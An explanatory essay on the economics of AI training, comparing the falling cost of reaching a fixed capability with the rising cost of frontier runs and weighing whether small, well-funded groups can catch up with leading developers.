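# The falling cost of a fixed AI capability and the rising cost of the frontier

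## Two costs that move in opposite directions

Training an AI model means running a very large calculation on specialised chips. "The cost of training" can refer to the price of reaching a fixed level of performance, which falls every year, or to the price of training the largest models anyone is building at the time, which rises.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost of training language models has also fallen. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took at least $4.6 million of rented computing to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

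Meanwhile, the cost of the largest training runs is growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute updated in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training cost $2 million for GPT-3, $40 million for GPT-4 (March 2023) and $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), in 2023 dollars. The growth rate published with those estimates, which covers models going back to 2016, is lower, at a factor of 2.4 a year. At either rate, the cost grows tenfold in less than three years.

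The *frontier* is the most capable models at a given date and the developers who make them. A *fixed capability* is a level of performance, like the 93% on ImageNet, held constant so that its cost can be compared across years. A *small group* here means one with a budget of $1 million to $10 million for training a model, which stays the same from year to year.

### What a training run is, and what it buys

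A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. In a training run, a computer feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the right one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge amount of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. Pre-training on a broad range of text and images takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

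The usual measure of a training run's size is its *training compute*, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is in FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn such counts into dollars with a short formula:

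$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real run achieves. On a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (their figure for Nvidia's H800), at 25% utilisation and a rent of $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Their ranges for utilisation and rent put the cost of the same run anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million, so any single estimate is rough. At the middle values, a small group with $10 million can buy about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4 and a little under 1% of that for Grok 4.

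Developers pay for more FLOP because more has reliably bought better models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve as the model, its data and its training compute grow. The usual form of such a *scaling law* is

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

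where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent α tends to be small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor, which is why budgets have to multiply for progress to look steady.

The pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, but why it holds is still an open problem, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) studies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, therefore presents the formula as a local empirical model whose slopes differ from one setting to another.

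Loss is also not what people ultimately want from a model. Pilz and colleagues distinguish *performance*, a quantitative measure such as loss, from *capabilities*, the real-world problems a model can solve, which may appear abruptly while loss declines smoothly. Training compute is also only one source of capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since the start of 2025 have increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when people use them.

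### How the two savings multiply

A fixed capability gets cheaper for two reasons.

*Hardware price-performance* is the number of operations that a dollar buys. If $1 million of chip rental pays for 4 × 10²³ FLOP this year and 6 × 10²³ next year, it has risen by a factor of 1.5. That is close to the rate which Epoch AI reports for AI chips since 2023, 1.49 a year. Training compute at the frontier has grown much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, and the developers make up the difference with money. (Five divided by 1.49 is about 3.4, which fits the dashboard's 3.5 for cost.)

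*Algorithmic efficiency* improves when a given level of performance takes less compute. A well-known improvement came from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes and concluded that the large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, and that size and data should grow in proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (the adjustable numbers) and four times the data. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests, and the improvement didn't require faster chips. It also meant that a developer content with Gopher's level could reach it with less compute than Gopher took.

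Pilz and colleagues put the two together. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h stands for the hardware. Those operations yield performance p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for the training method. So

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

and the combined function, from dollars to performance, is what they call *compute efficiency*. The savings multiply because they act one after the other: better methods cut the number of operations, and better chips cut the price of each operation that remains.

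Suppose a model costs $90 million to train today. A year later, chips provide 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, and training methods need a third of the compute (a figure chosen for the example). Better chips alone would reduce the cost to $60 million, and better methods alone would reduce it to $30 million. Together they reduce it to $20 million, the original cost divided by 4.5. After a second year at the same rates, the model costs $4.4 million to train, which a small group can afford.

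The saving depends on the follower having enough training data, which Pilz and colleagues assume in their model. The two factors also sometimes overlap. The move to less precise number formats, for instance, depended on both chips and software, so an analyst who counts the whole gain under both factors will overstate the saving.

The drop from $90 million to $4.4 million is an *access effect*, since more people can afford that level of performance. The same improvements also have a *performance effect*. A developer who still spends $90 million in the third year gets 2.25 times as many operations as before, and each operation is nine times as effective. Multiplied together, these gains give the developer about 20 times the *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year.

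Leaders, however, have been raising their budgets. If this one increases its spending by a factor of 3.5 each year, it spends $1.1 billion in the third year, when the small group spends $4.4 million to reproduce the old $90 million model. The *lag* between them is then two years, and the *spending ratio*, the leader's budget divided by the follower's, is about 250. As long as both have the same chips and methods, their effective compute also differs by a factor of 250, whatever the rate of technical progress. How much difference in ability that makes is disputed.

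### The final run, the development and the use

Most published training costs, including the ones above, cover only the final training run, and estimates for that run depend on how the hardware is counted. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the run itself cost $40 million. The second figure is smaller because the chips could still be used afterwards, so it counts only energy and the value the hardware lost during training. Renting the hardware costs about twice this "amortised" figure on average, which probably explains much of the gap between the $2 million and $4.6 million estimates for GPT-3. A small group will usually have to rent, so it should expect to pay the higher rental cost, but it does not need the money to buy the hardware outright.

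Besides the final training run, developing a model involves smaller trial runs, failed runs, evaluation, and the staff who do this work. Cottier and colleagues studied four models in detail: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, which was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They assumed that all of development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. Their summary of the study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), splits the total as follows.

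| Part of development cost | Share, 2024 estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and the links between them | 47–67% |
| Research and engineering staff, including company shares | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

The current version of the full paper gives 64% as the upper end for the hardware share. The staff share is the least certain because it is based on the number of contributors each developer listed and on guesses about how much of their time they spent on the model. The estimates also exclude data purchases and most data-centre construction.

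More recent accounts suggest that final runs are an even smaller part of the total. Denain and Wu find that they made up 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclose their compute spending. These totals cover everything a company tries, including models it never releases, so they are not directly comparable with the multiple of 1.2 to 4 for a single model. But they do suggest that the multiple is a poor guide to the cost of staying at the frontier. On staff spending, the filings are closer to the older accounts. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025.

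Running the finished model, called *inference*, is a separate cost. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, compared with the $5 billion for research and development. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference grows with the amount of work the model does. Totals for "compute" often combine the two. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's committed compute spending for 2026 at roughly $50 billion, which is not the cost of training a single model.

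A group that only wants to repeat what others have done can skip many of the experiments, because the leaders have already found out which ideas work. According to Denain and Wu, this knowledge spreads through publications, rumours, close study of a released model's behaviour, training on a stronger model's outputs (*distillation*), and simply knowing that something is possible. The group can also avoid paying for unreleased models and much of the research staff. If it has no customers, it avoids most of the inference costs too, unless it wants to run many copies of its model. It still has to pay for the final training run, the data, and engineers good enough to carry out a large run.

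If final runs are 10 to 23% of research compute, a follower who could skip everything else would pay only that share of the pioneer's compute bill. This is the most a follower could save, and the saving happens only once. At the example's 4.5-fold yearly improvement, it equals the saving from waiting one to one and a half years. The evidence that followers save this much is thin, and Denain and Wu themselves call it inconclusive. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits the idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and MiniMax's would drop to about 12% without one family of video models.

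### The question of the small hidden project

A few dozen people with several million dollars and a wish to avoid attention could not train a model as capable as today's best, because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. If costs keep falling, they may be able to do it later. It is unclear how long that would take, and whether the model would still give them any power once the leading developers have built more capable ones.

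There are four views on this.

- Leaders stay ahead as costs fall, because every saving that reaches the small group reaches them as well, on a far larger budget; this is the position of Pilz and colleagues.
- Small budgets end up close to the frontier, because each further multiple of compute adds less and less, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue.
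- A fixed level of danger is what counts, because a model that can help its owner build a biological weapon remains able to do so however good the leaders' models have become.
- A small group could overtake the leaders, because it might find a much better training method and keep it secret.

The first two views can both be right about the same models if they are based on different measures of performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which extends the "meek models" argument, argues that the outcome depends on whether the measure is *bounded*, like the percentage of correct answers on a test, or *unbounded*, like the length of task that a model can complete. The other disagreement is about whether the small group would need a model that reaches a certain level or one that is ahead of everyone else's to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is enough superiority for one actor to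 dominate the world despite all opposition.

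## The view that leaders stay ahead as costs fall

Pilz and colleagues think cheaper training helps small developers but doesn't change the order in which developers reach each new capability, because large developers get the same savings.

The argument began with data rather than compute. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examined the intuition that companies with huge datasets would lose their advantage once algorithms could learn from fewer examples. They let f(d) stand for the performance a system reaches with d examples, and assumed that more data always helps, though eventually by less and less. Better algorithms make d examples as useful as a larger number, g(d), used to be, so performance rises from f(d) to f(g(d)). Any such improvement produces both the performance effect, in which those who keep the same dataset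 get better performance, and the access effect, in which those who want only the old level f(d) need fewer examples.

The form of g determines how the gap changes. Suppose a leader has a million examples and a follower has 10,000. If the improvement is worth an extra million examples to each, the leader's advantage falls from 100-fold to about twofold. If it doubles the value of every example, the advantage stays at 100-fold. The leader remains ahead either way, and Tucker and colleagues point out that the ranking can't change while everyone has the same algorithms and keeps the same data.

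Most gains in compute efficiency multiply every developer's effective compute by the same factor, which leaves the ratio between any two developers unchanged, as in the earlier example. Some gains favour the developer that buys more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), innovations such as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

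### Three developers and one capability

Pilz and colleagues apply their formula, p = f_a(f_h(i)), to three kinds of developer as chips and methods improve. A large compute investor spends to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI into its products, spends a good deal but doesn't try to lead. The third kind, which includes individuals, academic researchers and small collaborative projects, has little compute. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level.

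Their diagram has no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative. Reaching Capability X costs $300 million at time 0, and the cost falls by a factor of 4.5 at each step, the yearly rate in the earlier example. The last three columns show each developer's budget divided by that cost, so a developer has the capability once its ratio reaches 1.

| Time | Cost of Capability X | Large investor, $100 million | Secondary actor, $20 million | Small group, $4 million |
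|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 million | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1 | $67 million | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 2 | $15 million | 6.8 | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| 3 | $3.3 million | 30 | 6.1 | 1.2 |

Nobody has Capability X at time 0. The large investor reaches it at time 1 and the secondary actor at time 2. When the small group reaches it at time 3, the large investor can afford 30 times the effective compute it requires. The change that made Capability X 4.5 times cheaper for the small group also gave the large investor 4.5 times as much effective compute, so the large investor has 25 times the small group's effective compute in every row.

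With constant budgets, the lag has a simple form:

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{spending ratio})}{\ln(\text{yearly improvement factor})}$$

If the leader spends 25 times as much as the follower and compute efficiency improves 4.5-fold a year, the follower lags by about 2.1 years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the lag would fall to 1.4 years. Faster progress therefore shortens the lag but can't eliminate it.

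Having a capability before others do can be valuable, even if they catch up later. Language models trained with little compute struggled to write coherent sentences, but with more compute they became good enough for chatbots. When a capability appears at a threshold like this, Pilz and colleagues expect that only large investors will have it for a while. Tucker and colleagues note that efficiency gains can even make an industry more concentrated if they bring only a few companies past the threshold at which a product such as a self-driving car becomes usable.

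The curves in the 2023 paper are conceptual, and the paper makes no claim about their slopes. It therefore predicts the order in which developers reach a capability, but not how far apart they will be. That order nearly follows from the definitions, since more money buys more computing operations, more operations give better performance, and all developers have the same methods. The dispute is over how well these conditions describe actual developers and how much a lead in performance is worth.

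### What happens when the assumptions fail

Pilz and colleagues start with three simplifying assumptions: each developer's budget stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. They then drop each assumption.

Rising budgets widen the gap, because the increases have come mostly from the developers who already spent the most. AI companies' investment grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. If the leader multiplies its spending by 3.5 each year while compute efficiency improves by a factor of 4.5, a group with a fixed budget needs about 1.8 years to match each year of progress at the frontier, so its lag grows with every new model. Pilz and colleagues expect spending to grow exponentially for only a limited time.

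Unequal access to improvements also tends to favour the leaders. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods that developers keep private spread only through leaks, independent rediscovery and researchers who change employers. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and at lower cost than outside customers do. If AI models become good enough to speed up research on chips and algorithms, the leaders will be able to run more of these models.

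The formula allows a small group to be the one with the private method. The argument against this happening is that discovery takes money. Epoch AI observes that researchers need a lot of compute to find out whether an idea still works at large scale, and that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. But it also notes that developers short of compute have to look for risky ideas that save it, while a leader with an enormous training run loses more if a gamble fails. On balance, Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster, and points out that the developers with the most compute produced modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

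The gap closes when developers can use models that others trained. A developer that sells access to a frontier model on its own computers keeps control of the model, but loses that control if the model is released or stolen. Tucker and colleagues describe an improvement that is worth an extra million examples to everyone, and so helps those with the least data most. A released model has a similar effect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a commercial interest in the matter, says Chinese models are close to American ones partly because of distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs.

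A follower that only copies can get no further than the model it copies. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, defends a scenario in which China steals American methods and finished models but still lags by three to six months through 2028 because it has less compute. A scenario isn't evidence, but this one shows how leaders could stay ahead despite a good deal of theft if they keep advancing.

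### Ceilings, captured markets and close contests

Pilz and colleagues describe three situations in which a lead in performance and the advantage it brings come apart.

If performance has a ceiling, leaders can lose their lead. Programs that identify handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Since then, larger budgets have bought almost no further improvement, while the price of reaching that level has kept falling for everyone else. The ceiling can also be practical. A voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed list of commands doesn't become more useful when its speech model learns rare words. The "meek models" argument starts from the idea that rapidly diminishing returns could have much the same effect without any ceiling.

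Tucker and colleagues also warn that small improvements near the maximum score can matter more than they appear to. If a system performs a task correctly with probability p, the expected number of successes before its first error is p/(1 − p). Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point, but it raises that number from 99 to 999. For a job of 100 steps that must all go right, the chance of success rises from 37% to 90%. A leader close to the maximum score may therefore gain more from a tiny improvement than a follower gains from a large one.

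A company that was once ahead can keep its customers after others match its performance, because switching is inconvenient or because its size lets it charge less. Pilz and colleagues mention Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software.

In close contests, a small lead can earn most of the reward. A slightly faster trading program takes the profit that a slower one would have made, and a slightly better legal argument wins the whole case. A short lead is also valuable in the ordinary market for AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who says that developers recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before it falls behind the frontier and competition cuts their margins. This helps explain why companies spend so heavily on an advantage that lasts less than a year.

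### DeepSeek and the national programmes

The view faced a public test in January 2025, when DeepSeek's models did nearly as well as leading American ones on some benchmarks, with much less training compute. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Sihao Huang argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that the low training compute of DeepSeek's V3 model was unsurprising, since algorithms had always become more efficient over time. They said the efficiency gains that gave DeepSeek access to an existing capability would probably let companies with larger clusters build more powerful systems.

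They also questioned whether DeepSeek had found its savings cheaply. The company had operated a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and reportedly had another of 50,000 H800s. It had probably needed much of that computing for trial and error. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that it needed four times as much computing to reach comparable results. DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence about what a few dozen people with $10 million could do.

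Heim's emphasis changed within months. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a RAND commentary from spring 2025, he expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and said the American advantage lay in the total number and quality of chips. Those chips can run models as well as train them. The 2023 paper had already noted that a leader near a performance ceiling can still run more copies of its model than anyone else. But if a country with far fewer chips can match the best models, even for a time, the biggest spender doesn't always have a clear lead in performance.

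Epoch AI's assessment in April 2026 was closer to the original view. It asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). Copying takes time even when the follower knows what to do. A training run might last three months, and the leaders advance during that time too. Large developers also learn from smaller ones by reading their papers. Epoch AI guessed that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. It called its evidence limited and did not rule out a large breakthrough. The assessment covers companies with a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but a small group's disadvantage in spending is more like 50- to 500-fold, if measured against the $500 million estimate for Grok 4.

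*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the same reasoning to countries, examining whether states that depend on American or Chinese models could train their own. It concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that such a model by definition lags behind what its adversaries may have. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability, and think the gap is more likely to widen than to close. The paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge wide uncertainty in the cost estimates.

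Woodward and Rogoyski also report a comparison that resembles the three-developer example. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on cyberattack tasks. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable closed models achieved the most severe outcome, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In another test, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to cross, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The follower had only just gained one capability that the leaders were already much better at, and had not yet gained the other. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results compare the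 most the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get.

### What follows for a small hidden project

A new capability that depends on general performance requires a higher level of it than any existing model has reached. If performance comes from effective compute, and the leaders' methods are at least as good as anyone else's, then the developers with the largest budgets will reach that level before a small group does. If the leaders spend 250 times as much as the small group, the group could get there first only with methods that produce about 250 times as much effective compute per dollar as the leaders' do.

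This makes a small hidden project unlikely to reach a capability first, but it could still get there later. In the table, the small group has Capability X at time 3, and the large investor's progress in the meantime doesn't make the group's model any less capable. Heim and Huang call the diffusion of capabilities inevitable, and Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same way as useful ones.

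Leaders are not always the first to reach a capability, because some capabilities don't need a large general model. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, over a thousand times less than GPT-3. Renting that much computing would cost about $220 at the middle values of Denain and Wu's formula, although the data and expertise cost far more. Similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and a small budget is hardly an obstacle to building them.

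A leader can also train a model with a dangerous capability and fail to notice it. Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities may become apparent only once a model is widely available. An outsider could then find and use such a capability before the leader knows about it, without paying for any training.

The leaders may also judge that a certain kind of model would be uncontrollable and refuse to build it. Chips and methods can still improve, so more and more people become able to build it. Pilz and colleagues think this would greatly increase the risk that somebody eventually does. If both larger developers in the table declined to build Capability X, the small group could be the first to have it, at time 3.

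## The view that small budgets end up close to the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much better the leader's model is than the follower's at any given time, which Pilz and colleagues left open. They argue that the difference eventually becomes very small, even if the leader multiplies its spending every year and the follower never increases its own. They call the follower's models "meek", after the biblical promise that the meek shall inherit the earth.

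### A constant budget against a growing one

The calculation puts fitted numbers into the usual scaling law for loss L and training compute C:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

Here the floor is 1.7. Ten times the compute removes 30% of the loss above it, which is the reducible loss.

Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP at the prices the paper assumes. For both of them, chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better training methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The follower keeps its budget at $1,000, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. The leader also multiplies its budget by 3.57 a year. (Frontier training compute grew fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and 5 divided by 1.4 is 3.57.) The leader's effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year, and the gap in loss after t years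 is

$$\Delta L(t) = 0.85\left(3.92^{-0.155t} - 14^{-0.155t}\right)$$

where 0.85 is the reducible loss that both developers start with. The follower's reducible loss falls by 19% each year and the leader's by 34%.

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap | Follower's loss as a multiple of leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
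| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 19 |

The gap opens in the first year because the leader cuts its loss by 0.285 and the follower by only 0.162. But the leader soon has little left to cut. Between years 3 and 5, it cuts its loss by 0.139 while the follower cuts its own by 0.155, so the gap starts to close.

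It peaks at the moment when both are improving by the same amount. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_h\,g_a\,g_i)}{\ln(g_h\,g_a)}\right)$$

where α is the exponent 0.155 and the three growth factors are those for hardware (g_h = 1.4), algorithms (g_a = 2.8) and investment (g_i = 3.57). The fraction inside the brackets is 2.64/1.37 = 1.93, and its logarithm is 0.66. Dividing by 0.155 × 1.27 gives about 3.3 years. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, an article for MIT's business school, gives roughly five years, which doesn't match the formula.

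The starting budget doesn't appear in the formula, so the same timing applies to a small group, counted from when its budget was enough to train a frontier model. For $10 million, that was around the end of 2021, between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Epoch AI's cost estimates, so the group's disadvantage in loss would have peaked around the start of 2025. This date is very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, from the earlier scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, the formula gives about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues say about 10), which moves the peak to around 2031.

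The gap closes because shared progress in chips and methods moves the follower towards the floor too, and the leader can't go below it. In year 10 the follower has only 0.102 of reducible loss left, so even a leader with unlimited compute would be at most 0.102 ahead. Diminishing returns alone would not close the gap, because without that progress the follower would stay at 0.85 while the leader approached the floor.

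Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changes little if the leader's spending slows down or stops growing after five years. The result therefore doesn't rely on the leader's budget reaching $110 trillion in year 20, which may seem implausible. If spending stops growing, the gap in year 10 is 0.064 under the formula instead of 0.088.

### From loss to test scores and prices

Gundlach and colleagues translated loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from international law to religion. Scores follow an S-curve, barely moving at first, then climbing quickly, then leveling off. Much like the gap in loss, the gap in scores starts small, grows and then closes.

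If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader keeps its advantage for longer. Its maximum advantage is smaller in the paper's graph, but only because no model in the data scored above 80%. A model that gets each answer right 80% of the time gets five in a row right only 33% of the time, so even the leader does badly on such tasks.

They also calculated how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of the two models predicts it better, with a 5% risk of error. The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which comes to 13 when the gap peaks and 30 in year 10. The number does rise, as they say, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, so it would be too strong to call the models indistinguishable. A human judge would need far more text, though.

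A small difference in average loss can also accompany a large difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues give arithmetic as an example. Very little text contains sums, so a model that can't do them has only a slightly higher average loss, but predicting those few tokens correctly requires learning the rules of arithmetic. They still expect most capabilities to improve as loss falls, though they describe this as speculation.

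Their data on actual models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks commercial models. They compared the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, with the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. The two scores converged quickly. They had expected this, because the cost of running a model of given quality has fallen even faster than the cost of training one. They assume that the effective size of the model a fixed sum can run grows ninefold a year, and a model ten times larger corresponds to about 100 times the training compute.

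But the price of using a model is poor evidence of what it cost to train. A company with a huge training budget can also sell a small, cheap model, so this convergence doesn't show that a small training budget was enough.

For training, the researchers had no compute figures, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute, which limited them to open-weight models. They call the result inconclusive, but if anything, it suggests that the gap between models of a fixed size and the best ones was constant or growing.

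They reply that models with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023, so their formula would put the gap's peak around 2027. That starting date is doubtful, since GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. With an earlier start, the gap should already be closing. They also acknowledge that the gap in MMLU-Pro scores was largest in 2023 and 2024, which doesn't fit the forecast from their training model. The case for convergence at small training budgets therefore still depends almost entirely on the formula.

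### Measures with a maximum and measures without one

The last column of the table grows while the gap shrinks. In year 10 the two developers differ by only 0.088 in loss, but the follower has seven times as much reducible loss as the leader. Whether they have converged depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters.

The original three researchers took up this problem with Alex Fogelson and Zachary Brown in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, published in July 2026. They keep the two developers but let P(C) be any measure of performance that never falls as compute, C, rises. A measure is "meek" if the difference between the leader's and follower's performance goes to zero in the long run, whatever the exponential growth rates of their effective compute, and "mighty" otherwise.

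Every bounded measure is meek. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same maximum and the difference between them disappears.

For unbounded measures, log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, is the dividing line between gaps that widen without limit and gaps that don't. When compute grows exponentially, log C rises by a fixed amount each year, and by more for the leader than for the follower. So if a measure gains one point with each tenfold increase in compute, the gap grows by the same amount every year. If the measure grows in proportion to log log C instead, the gap settles at a constant size.

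A measure therefore converges if and only if it grows more slowly than log log C. The theorem assumes that, beyond some point, the rate of improvement relative to log log C either never falls or never rises. This mild condition excludes measures that keep advancing in irregular bursts.

The function log log C grows very slowly. It rises by a fixed amount each time compute is squared, for instance from 10¹³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly today's frontier. The next rise of the same size would take 10⁵² FLOP. In practice, a measure with no maximum will usually preserve the leader's advantage.

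Two measures of the same skill can differ in whether they have a maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. That length has no maximum, whereas the share of one-hour tasks that a model completes can't go above 100%.

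*Two AI Metrics Diverged* projects both from the same trend, in which the leader's task length doubles every seven months and the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. The constants in its appendix give these values:

| Years since both were level | One-hour tasks completed, leader | One-hour tasks completed, follower | Task length, leader | Task length, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
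| 3.5 | 83% | 49% | 6.3 hours | 58 minutes |
| 7 | 99% | 87% | 400 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 10 | 99.97% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

The gap in success rates peaks at 34 percentage points after about three and a half years and falls below 3 points by year 10. Over the same period, the gap in task length grows from about five hours to about seven years of full-time work.

By year 10, a software engineer who has to check the model's code every hour anyway, and wants as few mistakes as possible, has little reason to pay for the leader's model. But an engineer who wants to hand over whole projects would find the follower's model inadequate.

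The paper describes these numbers as stylised estimates, not forecasts. The two developers are level when GPT-4 appears, so the follower's constant budget is about $40 million by Epoch AI's estimate, which is more than a small group has. METR expected training for autonomous work to make task length grow faster than the long-run trend, which would bring every row of the table forward.

The two measures diverge because small errors add up. If a model fails at each step of a task with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length. As the error rate approaches zero, it has less and less room to improve, while the length grows without limit.

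This explains the shape of the trend better than its speed. Under the scaling law above, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. At the paper's growth rates, the leader's task length would then double about every 22 months, a third as fast as METR's trend.

There is some direct evidence that the length of tasks models can complete is not near a ceiling. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods are nearly the same within each family. Task length rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. When each family and test was given its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation.

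The evidence is limited, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only two families, they inferred many of the task lengths from other test scores, and the curve levels off somewhat at the top. Some of that levelling off disappeared when they corrected for larger models having too little training data for their size. The theorem would predict convergence only if growth slowed enormously, to less than log log C.

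Task length could also stop distinguishing the two developers. METR's paper points out that a sufficiently general AI would have an infinite time horizon, meaning it could complete tasks of any length. If a finite amount of compute is enough for that, the follower eventually builds such an AI too. Their systems might still differ in speed, cost or the difficulty of the problems they can solve.

### Reinforcement learning and the floor

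Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to the training data. Predicting a fixed body of human text requires a limited set of abilities, and larger models use their extra compute to learn ever rarer ones. The researchers say they are uncertain whether their account of convergence applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers, receives a reward for good ones, and so could learn things that no human text contains.

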